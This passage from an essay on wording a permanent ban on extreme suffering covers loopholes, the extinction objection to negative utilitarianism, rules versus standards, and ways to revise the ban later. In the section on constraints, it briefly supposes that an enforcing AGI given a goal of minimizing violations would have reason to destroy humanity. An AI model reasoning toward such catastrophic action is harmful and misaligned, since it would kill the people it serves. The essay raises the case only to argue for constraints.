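Dividing decisions among many authorities can also create a loophole. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) counted 1,706 authorities with some role under the directive, 363 of which evaluate projects. It warns that having many authorities increases the risk of inconsistency, especially where each handles few cases. An applicant with laboratories in several places could look for the most lenient evaluator.

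A presumption that doubtful cases belong in the more serious class can help here as well. So can a review after the experiment by someone who doesn't work for the laboratory. But assessors who fear being too lenient will overstate severity. In Poland, representatives of animal protection groups sit on the ethics committees and often propose a higher severity class, and the government thinks the classes given in permits may be too high as a result. If a ban took effect at the top class, such caution could stop useful research that caused only moderate pain.

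### Moving the act outside the rule

The European Union excluded ordinary farming from its directive on animal experiments. A farmer may therefore castrate a piglet without anaesthetic in countries where farming law allows it. A researcher castrating a piglet in an experiment would normally have to use anaesthetic, even though the procedure is equally painful without it in both settings.

Work can also move abroad. The number of primates that French laboratories used for the first time fell by 21 per cent in 2023. The French government suggested that demand had dropped after the pandemic, but said it could not rule out supply problems or that the work had moved to countries with lower standards. Almost all use of the ascites method takes place in France, where the authorities have renewed permits for limited periods while laboratories develop other methods. They did this partly to maintain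 hospitals' supply of antibodies and partly to keep production from moving elsewhere.

A law can forbid people to order, pay for or knowingly profit from an act that they may not perform themselves. The Convention against Torture already covers officials who let others torture. Extending this to customers would make it harder to move cruel practices abroad, but a hospital would have to trace how every antibody it bought was made, and patients might go without a diagnosis if it couldn't. A ban that applied everywhere would leave no country where the act was legal, though an agent could still use a machine or an animal to inflict the suffering unless the ban covered that too.

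The directive closes one gap of this kind. It generally doesn't protect mammals before the last third of their development in the womb, so a researcher might alter an embryo early on and let the pain begin later. To prevent this, it also covers younger animals if they will live past that stage and are likely to suffer afterwards because of what the researcher did. The clause has few drawbacks because it is limited to a single manoeuvre and its conditions are exact.

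### A general clause against evasion

Drafters can't list every way around a permanent ban, and people would have a very long time to invent new ones. A general clause could forbid any arrangement whose main purpose is to evade the ban.

Obeying a limit and evading it can look alike. A driver who slows from 60 to 49 because the limit is 50 is doing what the legislators wanted, and so is a clinic that changes a treatment to reduce its pain from 9 to 7.9. But the jailer also chose 7.9 because of the law, so a clause based only on purpose would treat him and the clinic the same way.

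A better test would compare what the agent did with what he would have done without the ban. The clinic passes because its patients suffer less under the limit. The jailer fails if he would otherwise have inflicted one hour at 8, because his prisoner suffers far more than that. The relay of 60 copies also fails, since it leaves the amount of agony unchanged.

This test has no cutoff, at 8 or any other number, so an agent gains nothing by stopping just short of one. The enforcer must guess what people would have done, which is easier when the agent is a company with written plans than when it is a lone jailer. The enforcer must also decide when a longer, milder pain is worse than a short agony. Under a permanent ban, the enforcer might keep using the founders' answer long after people have learned to measure pain better.

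## What each scope would forbid in the long run

A rule without loopholes can still forbid the wrong things. The table shows how the four draft clauses apply to seven activities, given what people know and can do today. Where a cell has two entries, the first applies if creating a being doesn't count as causing its later pain, and the second if it does. For Draft 4, the matching question is whether never creating a being counts as preventing its pain. The row on children leaves out the pain of labour, which Draft 3 would also forbid causing.

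| Activity | Draft 1: deliberately inflicting extreme suffering | Draft 2: knowingly causing extreme suffering | Draft 3: knowingly causing any suffering | Draft 4: leaving preventable extreme suffering to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a prisoner for a confession | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Amputating a leg without anaesthetic to save a life | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
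| Having a child | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted / forbidden | Unclear |
| Leaving a wilderness alone | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden where rescue is safe, otherwise unclear |
| Sending microbes to a lifeless planet | Permitted | Permitted / unclear | Permitted / unclear | Unclear |
| Building a kind of mind nobody understands | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Unclear |
| Founding the settlement of one million | Permitted | Permitted / forbidden | Permitted / forbidden | Unclear / forbidden |

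No draft requires any of the seven, but Draft 4 requires the opposite of one. It forbids leaving a wilderness alone, so people would have to intervene in it.

The oddest entry is the amputation under Draft 4. Suppose the sailor will die over several days in agony unless the surgeon removes his crushed leg, which would cause him an hour of agony. Draft 4 requires the surgeon to shoot him instead, because that would prevent the agony of both the operation and the slow death, and the draft gives no weight to his life.

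Drafts 2 and 3 are most lenient when people know least about whether an act will cause suffering. If creating someone counts as causing their suffering, Draft 3 forbids having children. But it still allows a company to build a mind that might spend its whole existence in agony, because nobody knows whether that mind can feel anything.

Sending microbes to a lifeless planet falls between these cases. One capsule will probably fail, but someone who sends a million may be nearly sure that animals will eventually suffer somewhere. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, asks whether evolution brings more suffering than happiness, in which case it would be better to leave the planet lifeless. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* adds that the answer depends on which theory of value is right and on whether life is common nearby. Neither point matters under Drafts 2 and 3, which depend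 only on what the senders know.

If creation counts as causing, Draft 2 again forbids the founders to plan the same births that it allows each couple to have. If "knowingly" means that a case of extreme suffering is more likely than not, a single plan can include at most 692 births at the settlement's rate of cluster headaches. Draft 2 also protects existing wilderness better than restored wilderness, since a park service may leave wolves where they are but may not bring them back to a valley where it knows they will eat some deer alive.

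Many of these entries would change over the life of a permanent rule. Better anaesthetics would make more operations lawful. Creating new minds could go from permitted to forbidden as science improves, because their makers would know about the suffering they were causing.

### Which change costs most

A drafter could widen the ban in Draft 1 in four ways. One is to extend it from deliberate to foreseen suffering, which would forbid emergency surgery without anaesthetic. This could also forbid any project so large that some people will predictably suffer because of it, such as a road network on which some drivers will burn to death. Taking account of consent and duties of care would solve part of this problem, but both would bring back the balancing that Draft 2 leaves out.

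Extending a ban on deliberate infliction from extreme suffering to all suffering would have smaller drawbacks. It would stop a teacher from keeping a pupil in at break with the aim of making him dislike it, and it would rule out most punishment. Extending a ban on deliberate infliction to cover created beings would have almost no drawbacks.

Extending the ban from acts to omissions would restrict people more than any other single change, because it would apply to everything they do, whereas the other changes limit only what they may do to others. Even having a child might be forbidden, since the money and time spent raising her could prevent someone else's agony.

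Combining these changes doesn't simply add their drawbacks together. The next table shows the effects of combining the first three, again leaving aside labour pains.

| State of mind | Intensity | Does creating count as causing? | One couple has a child | Founders plan a million births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Extreme or any | Yes or no | Permitted | Permitted |
| Foreseen | Extreme | No | Permitted | Permitted |
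| Foreseen | Any | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| Foreseen | Extreme | Yes | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Foreseen | Any | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |

All three changes together forbid every human birth. If any one is missing, a couple can still have a child, because they can answer that they don't aim at the pain, that they can't predict agony for their particular child, or that having a child isn't causing its pain.

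A permanent ban on causing any foreseen suffering would forbid having children, however good their lives would be, because every child will suffer at some point. Benatar defends a similar conclusion with claims about value, but a drafting committee could reach it by accident if it made the ban permanent, applied it to all suffering and included foreseen suffering because each clause seemed humane. If everyone obeyed, the last people would die about a century later, unless engineers first found a way to create people who never suffer.

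### The extinction objection

Draft 4's advice to shoot the sailor raises a small version of an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering and give happiness no weight. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should demand "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), imagined a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so on this view the ruler ought to kill them all to reduce suffering. Smart thought that would obviously be wicked. He added that the view also favours ordinary murder, since most people would suffer less from a brief stab in the back than from the toothache and illness ahead of them.

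Smart admitted that his example doesn't quite work against Popper, who also had principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny, which a ruler who blew up the world would presumably break. Smart answered that these principles rest on the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, and that there is no long run once the weapon has been used. This is a good answer to someone who justifies every rule by how much suffering it prevents, but not to someone who thinks tyranny is wrong in itself.

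Roger Crisp, in *Would Extinction be so Bad?* (2021), questions most philosophers' view that extinction is so clearly bad that any theory favouring it must be false. He imagines that you could deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all life on Earth at once. If you let it hit, you prevent a great deal of happiness but also a great deal of torture. Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good can make up for even one hour of torture by electric shock. If that belief is true, the best outcome is for the asteroid to hit.

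Crisp develops the argument in *Pessimism about the Future*, where he considers a difficulty about dividing the hour of torture into seconds. Suppose someone offers you an enormously long happy life containing 3,600 separate seconds of the torture, each far from the next. It seems a mistake to choose death instead. Crisp replies first that we may underestimate how bad those seconds are in total, and second that torture also involves dread and despair, which nobody can appreciate by considering one moment at a time. The second reply is more convincing, but it suggests that the scattered seconds leave out part of what makes the hour so terrible.

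Crisp also suspects that people favour the world partly because it already exists. He asks whether you would let a new world come into being that would contain billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones. Many who would save the Earth might hesitate to allow this. But he claims only that pessimism is as reasonable as optimism, and he grants that someone could just as reasonably believe in an experience so good that it outweighs any amount of bad. His argument is a reason to study the question, but it is a poor basis for a permanent rule that would require letting the asteroid hit.

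Lexical views about suffering seem open to Smart's objection too, because they imply that no future happiness can make up for a tortured life. Mogensen, who derives such a view without endorsing it, gives two reasons why it need not favour extinction. One is that the threshold could be a life so bad that we are unsure whether anyone will ever live it. That uncertainty is hard to maintain if the future is large. With 10<sup>28</sup> people to come, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in 10<sup>28</sup> for the expected number to be less than one. Nor does this reason help a drafter whose threshold is an hour of torture, since many people have already been tortured for that long.

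His other reason is that the view only ranks populations. We may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is best, just as a doctor may have reasons not to kill a patient that don't depend on the total amount of good. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that the view only rules out *goods* outweighing a tortured life. Killing and rights violations are bads, and they could be as serious as torture. In practice, extinction might not end suffering either. If humanity died out, animals would go on suffering in the wild, and if all life died out, it might evolve again. A surviving civilization might instead learn to abolish suffering.

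In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) replaces the aim of minimizing suffering with a theory of value based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

### Whether rival theories do better

Critics who raise the extinction objection often prefer traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that this theory has the same problem. Suppose someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with beings, such as modified animals or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. It would be right even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering, as long as their replacements would have greater total well-being.

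Knutsson finds these implications worse than those of negative utilitarianism, because he considers killing to prevent something terrible among the least objectionable kinds of killing. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. But most of the ruler's victims would be neither in agony nor dangerous, so these examples justify much less than killing them all.

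He is right to draw the more modest conclusion that someone choosing between the two theories can't reject the negative one merely because it could recommend killing everyone. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* reports that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, agrees that many common objections to it have counterparts against the traditional version. He offers new objections that he thinks have no such counterparts, but the reply disputes this. None of this defends either theory against people who think killing everyone is wrong whatever the totals.

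### Why a constraint doesn't require ending life

Both kinds of utilitarianism require an agent to improve a total, and killing people sometimes improves it. Draft 1 is a constraint, so it gives Smart's ruler no total to improve. It requires him to refrain from torturing anyone, and he complies fully by leaving the weapon alone, however many other people commit torture afterwards. If Draft 1 were a goal, he would have to compare all the torture still to come with an empty world, where there would be none. An enforcing AGI whose goal was to minimize violations would have the same reason to use the weapon.

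Draft 1 doesn't forbid using the weapon either, because the destruction would be painless. The founders would need a separate law against killing. That law wouldn't be enough for Draft 4, which would still forbid anyone to deflect Crisp's asteroid. The drafters would have to add that ending life, or letting it end, doesn't count as preventing suffering.

A constraint can also lead to extinction without requiring anyone to kill. Draft 3 would do this if it forbade every birth. The Center for Reducing Suffering expects most people to find extinction through voluntary childlessness far less bad than violent destruction. That is probably true, but childlessness would not be voluntary for people who wanted children and obeyed a ban they couldn't repeal.

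### What a ban could cost

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that on most plausible moral views, a civilization could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still miss most of the value within its reach. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between the two.

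One of their models calculates the value of a future by multiplying separate factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Six factors scoring 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02, so one bad score ruins an otherwise excellent future. Their list of possible mistakes includes banning the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, and allowing too much suffering for the sake of autonomy. A permanent prohibition could therefore cause a great loss or prevent one.

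How much value a ban would lose depends on how value grows with resources. On some views, it grows in proportion to them without limit, so a flourishing society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. On others, value has an upper limit that a modest civilization could nearly reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a free and happy society of a hundred billion people who mostly stay near the Sun, which they score at 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on a limited one. Draft 2 would forbid planned colonies in space if creation counted as causing. If that kept people near the Sun, the loss would be 99.99 per cent of the possible value on the first view and 20 per cent on the second.

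A future that scores 0.0001 need not be barren or hollow, according to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. It could be far better than the present world, and its score would be low mainly because much more might have been possible.

Draft 1 would rule out almost nothing of value on most of these views. Very little happiness, desire satisfaction, or goods such as friendship and knowledge depends on deliberately putting someone in agony. The same is true on unlimited views, unless the best use of resources requires torture. On a view that no good can outweigh extreme suffering, no good that Draft 1 ruled out could justify allowing that suffering. The exceptions are views that value the agony itself, such as a belief that the worst criminals deserve it, and perhaps views that prize painful ordeals people choose for themselves.

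Some views would even count a ban as an enormous gain. On one such view, goods and bads each have a ceiling, and we total them separately before combining them. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that a civilization spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars would then score below 0.5 if it used one star's resources for bad things. Draft 1 wouldn't prevent this, because neglect and accidents could easily cause that much suffering. A ban that ended reproduction wouldn't help either, because an empty world scores 0.

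The settlement of one million shows the loss on a smaller scale. Suppose each of the 1,000 people with cluster headaches has 25 hours of extreme pain a year for forty years. That makes 1,000 hours each and a million hours altogether. If founding the settlement counts as causing the pain, Draft 2 prevents those million hours by preventing a million lives, one for each hour of extreme pain. Nora's parents faced the same choice, except that most of the million would never have an attack. Draft 1 would let the founders go ahead but wouldn't make them pay for doctors.

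## Moral coverage against precise wording

Draft 1 would do nothing about the settlers' headaches, or about most other extreme suffering, which comes mainly from illness, accidents, predators and neglect. But it is short, nearly everyone already condemns what it forbids, and a court can usually recognize a torturer. The other drafts cover more of what matters, but they depend on words such as "knowingly", "cause" and "preventable", which readers in ten thousand years may reinterpret to suit themselves.

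A broader rule also needs exceptions. Bostrom and Shulman, who oppose creating suffering digital minds for entertainment, would still allow a contented digital actor to play a character in agony, as human actors do, but not if the performance worked by creating a character inside the actor's mind who really suffered. An audience couldn't tell the two performances apart, so somebody would have to inspect the actor's mind.

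But broad wording can help people to agree if it is also vague, because each side can hope that later judges will take its view. In *Torture and Positive Law* (2004), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes how a British delegate named Cocks asked the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 to declare that it would be better for society to perish than to permit torture. His colleagues applauded but left the declaration out of their report. The states accepted a ban on "inhuman or degrading treatment" as well as torture, although that phrase covers much more and is much less definite.

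### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 a rule and a duty to drive carefully a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, for example by asking whether this driver was careful on this wet road. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers must study the possible cases in advance, but they are easier to apply because drivers and judges don't have to work out the answer each time. Kaplow therefore favours rules for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

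A ban meant to last a million years would apply to so many acts that a rule would be worth writing even if it took a great deal of work. But those acts would also vary more than the acts under any existing law, and nobody can study cases about minds that don't exist yet.

Kaplow also stresses that how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions, a point he returns to in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). In MacAskill's sketch, if the constitution forbids "extreme suffering" and the stored AGI's understanding of that phrase never changes, the clause looks like a standard but works like a rule, because the founders have fixed its content in advance without knowing what it is. Before making the constitution permanent, they could discover some of that content by putting thousands of cases to the AGI, though not cases involving inventions nobody had thought of,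 and they could reword the clause if they disliked the answers.

Some conduct is too varied for any measurable limit to cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, this is why traffic law needs a rule against careless driving as well as a speed limit. A list of torture methods would likewise always leave some out, since torturers can use water, noise, drugs or threats to a prisoner's child. In his chapter *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, Waldron considers another advantage of words like "reasonable", that they make people think about what they are doing.

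People may interpret a vague law differently from the officials who enforce it. In a borderline case, nobody can use the law as a guide, and a judge who rules against the defendant imposes a duty that didn't clearly exist when the defendant acted. Partly for this reason, American criminal laws must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what they forbid, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson thinks vagueness in law is sometimes good but warns against overestimating its value.

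Careful drafting can reduce vagueness but probably can't remove it. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) gives the example of an Ontario regulation that forbade people to take a bullfrog unless its tibia, a leg bone, was at least five centimetres long. The drafters avoided words like "adult" and "large", but a hunter might still catch a frog with one long tibia and one short one, or with a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape.

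Endicott suggests that a vague word applies to whatever is similar enough to its paradigms, the examples everyone accepts. Anyone who knows English and knows what the rack was knows that it was cruel. Ronald Dworkin held that a new interpretation could overturn any single paradigm, as happened to the idea that courtesy requires men to stand when a woman enters the room. Endicott replies that some paradigms are more secure than that. A critic who denied that the *Odyssey* was an epic poem would just be using a different concept of an epic.

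He grants that people might start doing so tomorrow, and a permanent ban has to account for that. Officials could keep the word "cruel", change the concept behind it, and bring back the rack. Drafters could make this harder by writing the paradigms into the clause, so that officials would have to defy the text openly.

### Whether an exact line invites people to approach it

A taxpayer has a legitimate interest in knowing exactly how much she may deduct, and a driver has one in knowing how fast he may go. Waldron contrasts them with a husband who wants to know how hard he can push his wife before it counts as domestic violence. The husband has no legitimate interest in the answer, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all. Waldron thinks the 2002 memo on torture served a similar interest. The lawyers who wrote it assumed that interrogators could treat prisoners cruelly and only needed to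 know where cruelty became torture.

He doesn't think a vague ban is unfair to interrogators either, since someone who sets dogs on prisoners knows he is taking a risk. The criminal law text *§ 5.02 Statutory Clarity* quotes a similar remark by the House of Lords, that people who skate on thin ice can't expect a sign showing exactly where they will fall in.

One objection is that all interrogation involves pressure, so interrogators need to know how much they may use. Waldron answers that lawful pressure differs in kind from torture. A court can threaten a silent witness with prison without using pain to break her will. Alan Dershowitz, a law professor who has suggested judicial warrants for non-lethal torture, points out that prison can be more painful than brief torture. Waldron replies that prison works because people don't want it, and that it isn't literally painful. This reply is weak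 in a debate about suffering, because years of misery in a cell are suffering even if nothing hurts. But breaking someone's will with pain still seems different from giving her a reason to talk.

Waldron's argument depends on nobody having a good reason to come close to what the ban forbids. That is true of Draft 1, but dentists, surgeons, teachers and parents knowingly cause some suffering for good reasons, and under Draft 3 they would need to know what they may do. His defence of vague wording therefore works best for the narrow ban, which is also the easiest to word exactly. The broad bans need exact wording more but are harder to write that way.

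A drafter can also reply that a permanent rule can't rely on future judges who share its spirit. A judge who hates torture will read "severe pain" broadly, but one who serves a frightened or brutal government may not. Waldron himself says that even a constitutionally entrenched prohibition is only as strong as the moral and political consensus behind it. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on cruel punishment applies only to punishment for crimes, so it doesn't protect a schoolboy beaten by his teachers. In 2004 the English Court of Appeal allowed the government to rely on evidence that foreign agents might have obtained by torture, provided British agents had neither arranged the torture nor connived at it. The House of Lords overturned that decision a year later, but if a civilization has one fixed enforcer, no higher court can overturn the enforcer's decisions.

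Both sides can cite the 2002 memo. Waldron blames its authors for seeking an exact measure of "severe", a word that he thinks partly expresses a value judgement. But the word's vagueness let them supply their own measure, and they would have had more trouble approving waterboarding if the statute had named it. A list protects people well only against the methods it names. Drafters who expect hostile readers could name the worst known methods and add a general phrase for the rest.

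### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a ban's score is the percentage of morally important suffering it prevents, and a misread ban prevents none. A narrow ban covers 60 per cent of that suffering, and enforcers apply it as its makers intended with probability 0.95, so its expected score is 57. A broad ban covers all of it, and enforcers apply it as intended with probability *p*, so its expected score is 100*p*. The broad ban does better whenever *p* is above 0.57.

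Even that is hard to achieve when a ban is permanent. Suppose that in each century there is a small chance that enforcers start to misread the ban, and that nobody ever corrects them. To have a 0.95 chance of lasting a million years, the narrow ban can have only about a one-in-195,000 chance of being misread per century. The broad ban does equally well with a 0.57 chance of lasting that long, so its chance of being misread can be about one in 18,000 per century, eleven times as high. But if that chance were 1 per cent per century, *p* would fall below 0.57 in less than 6,000 years.

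A broad ban may also forbid good things, such as useful medical treatment or having children. Suppose that forbidding them subtracts *c* points on the same scale, and that the narrow ban loses no points this way. If the wording itself forbids them, the broad ban loses these points when enforcers apply it as meant, and its expected score is *p*(100 − *c*). If they are forbidden only when enforcers misread the ban, the score is 100*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If they are forbidden either way, the score is 100*p* − *c*. The table shows how high *p* must be for the broad ban to score as well as the narrow one.

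| Cost in points | Cost arises only when applied as meant | Cost arises only when misread | Cost arises either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 100 | Impossible | 0.79 | Impossible |

A reliable enough enforcer always makes the broad ban better if the loss comes only from misreading, but no enforcer can do so if the loss comes from the wording and exceeds 43 points. Draft 3's wording causes such a loss if creating someone counts as causing her pain, because an enforcer who forbade every birth would be reading it correctly.

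The figure of 60 per cent matters as much as *p*, and it is probably too high for anyone who counts all suffering equally. If deliberate torture made up only 10 per cent of what matters, Draft 1, the narrow ban, would score 9.5, and a broad ban with no drawbacks would do better at any *p* above 0.095. Someone who thinks deliberate cruelty is a special kind of wrong would choose a much higher figure. Two people could therefore agree on how reliable the enforcers are and still choose different bans.

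A misread ban may still prevent some suffering. If either ban would prevent 30 points of suffering when misread, a broad ban without drawbacks needs a *p* of only about 0.41.

### What a narrow ban leaves open

Individuals are usually free to do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so a constitution that forbids only torture may seem to permit everything milder. Waldron quotes the legal scholar Sanford Levinson, who worries that people who regard torture as uniquely dreadful will be tempted to see "merely" inhuman treatment as permissible. Drafters can add a sentence denying that the ban permits whatever it leaves out. That would stop lawyers from citing the ban in defence of lesser cruelty, but it wouldn't require anyone to outlaw that cruelty.

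A narrow ban might also draw attention away from lesser suffering. After celebrating the end of torture, voters and donors might feel they had dealt with suffering and lose interest in hospitals or farm animals. Marcy Strauss, a law professor, worries instead that if almost anything counts as torture, the word will lose some of its power to shock. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the judges in Ireland v. United Kingdom, asked what people would call tearing out fingernails if they already used "torture" for hooding and sleep deprivation.

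There is little evidence for either worry. Europe's experience is mildly reassuring about narrow definitions, because its court reserved "torture" for the worst cases but still treated lesser cruelty as absolutely forbidden, and later became more willing to find torture.

The line may also reflect what people don't yet know. In 1907 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on torture described the subject as only of historical interest in Europe. Someone drafting a permanent constitution that year might have left torture out as a solved problem. Today's drafters could be as wrong about which beings can suffer, and a ban that protected only vertebrates would permanently exclude any shrimps or machines that turned out to feel agony.

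Drafters can partly avoid this mistake by defining the forbidden acts narrowly and the protected beings broadly. If Draft 1 covers "any being that can suffer", it protects beings that nobody has yet recognized as sentient. This adds little burden, because people can obey by not trying to hurt anything. Enforcers would still have to work out which beings qualify, and could get that wrong.

### Ways to correct the line later

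Drafters who can't be sure what the ban should cover can let later generations change part of its scope. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Arrangement | If the founders left out something bad | If they forbade something good | If later rulers want to allow torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent core with ordinary law around it | Legislators can forbid it, and can later repeal the law | Legislators can permit it unless the core forbids it | The core forbids it |
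| Permanent ban that can widen but never shrink | Later generations can forbid it forever | Nobody can permit it | The ban forbids it |
| Provisional ban with reviews | Reviewers can forbid it | Reviewers can permit it | They can try to influence the next review |

Waldron suggests that Europe's ban, like the first arrangement, could be read as a rule surrounded by a standard. He compares it to a speed limit combined with a duty never to drive unreasonably fast. The standard removes much of the benefit of stopping just short of what the rule forbids. When the European Court decided that the British government's five techniques were not torture, the government gained little because the techniques were still illegal.

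Ordinary law could supplement a permanent core in many ways. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, a companion to the blog essay on provisional bans, lists several measures that fall short of banning digital minds altogether. Developers might have to test systems before release and get a licence for those with more signs of deserving moral concern. Governments could tax such systems according to how likely they are to deserve that concern and how badly they might be mistreated. The companion essay proposes giving priority to preventing the kinds of mind that are open to the worst mistreatment. Legislators could adjust all these measures as knowledge improved.

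In the numerical example, suppose that ordinary law prevents half of the 40 points of suffering that the narrow ban doesn't cover. The narrow ban and ordinary law together then score 77, so the broad ban needs a *p* above 0.77 even if it forbids nothing good. But ordinary law is most likely to fail when people stop caring about the victims, which is when the victims need it most. Making that law permanent would prevent this failure, but would turn the combination into a broad ban.

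A clause that lets the ban widen but never shrink will appeal to people who see moral progress mainly as protecting more victims. It would also have ruled out the 2002 memo's definition of torture. But it makes every mistaken extension permanent. If each century had a 1 per cent chance of one bad extension, we should expect a hundred of them in a million years. Even one could be disastrous if it extended the ban to all foreseen suffering and counted having a child as causing the child's pain.

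People could also use such a clause in bad faith. A ruling church might declare that blasphemy deliberately inflicts extreme suffering on believers and add it to the ban. Even if the church lost power a century later, nobody could remove the addition.

It isn't always clear what counts as widening, either. Suppose scientists replace a pain score of 9 with a better test for agony, one that includes some pains the old test missed and excludes some it wrongly covered. The new test is neither wider nor narrower than the old one, so the clause would require enforcers to keep using both. Under a ban that covers omissions, extensions could also conflict. If one generation required rangers to save deer from wolves and another to save wolves from starving, rangers might be unable to do both, and nobody could withdraw either duty.

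Legislators who know all this may refuse to widen the ban even when they should. A parliament that thought shrimps had a 70 per cent chance of being able to suffer might pass an ordinary law to protect them but hesitate to bind everyone forever. A trial period would help. Each extension could lapse after fifty years unless people who had lived under it voted to keep it. This would let people correct mistakes that soon became obvious, but fifty years is far too long to wait if the mistake has stopped all births.

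The third arrangement, a provisional ban, comes from *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, which suggests that even people who want to forbid digital minds forever might accept it as a compromise, since the alternative may be no rule at all. The essay also says that the conditions for lifting the ban should perhaps be stricter if lifting it would be hard to reverse. Creating minds is hard to reverse because a government that regretted it could stop further creation but would still have to protect the minds that already existed.

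The essay recommends a way to adjust the conditions as evidence changes. This is sensible, but it gives control of the ban to whoever makes the adjustments, and a company that wants to sell digital minds will press for conditions that are easy to meet. Some conditions may also be circular. For example, the essay considers lifting the ban once a process of deliberation about civilization's long-term future endorses doing so, but digital minds might already have to exist to take part in that process or provide evidence for it.

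A provisional ban makes more sense for kinds of mind that nobody understands than for deliberate torture. A scheduled review of a torture ban would mostly give people who wanted to bring torture back a regular chance to try.
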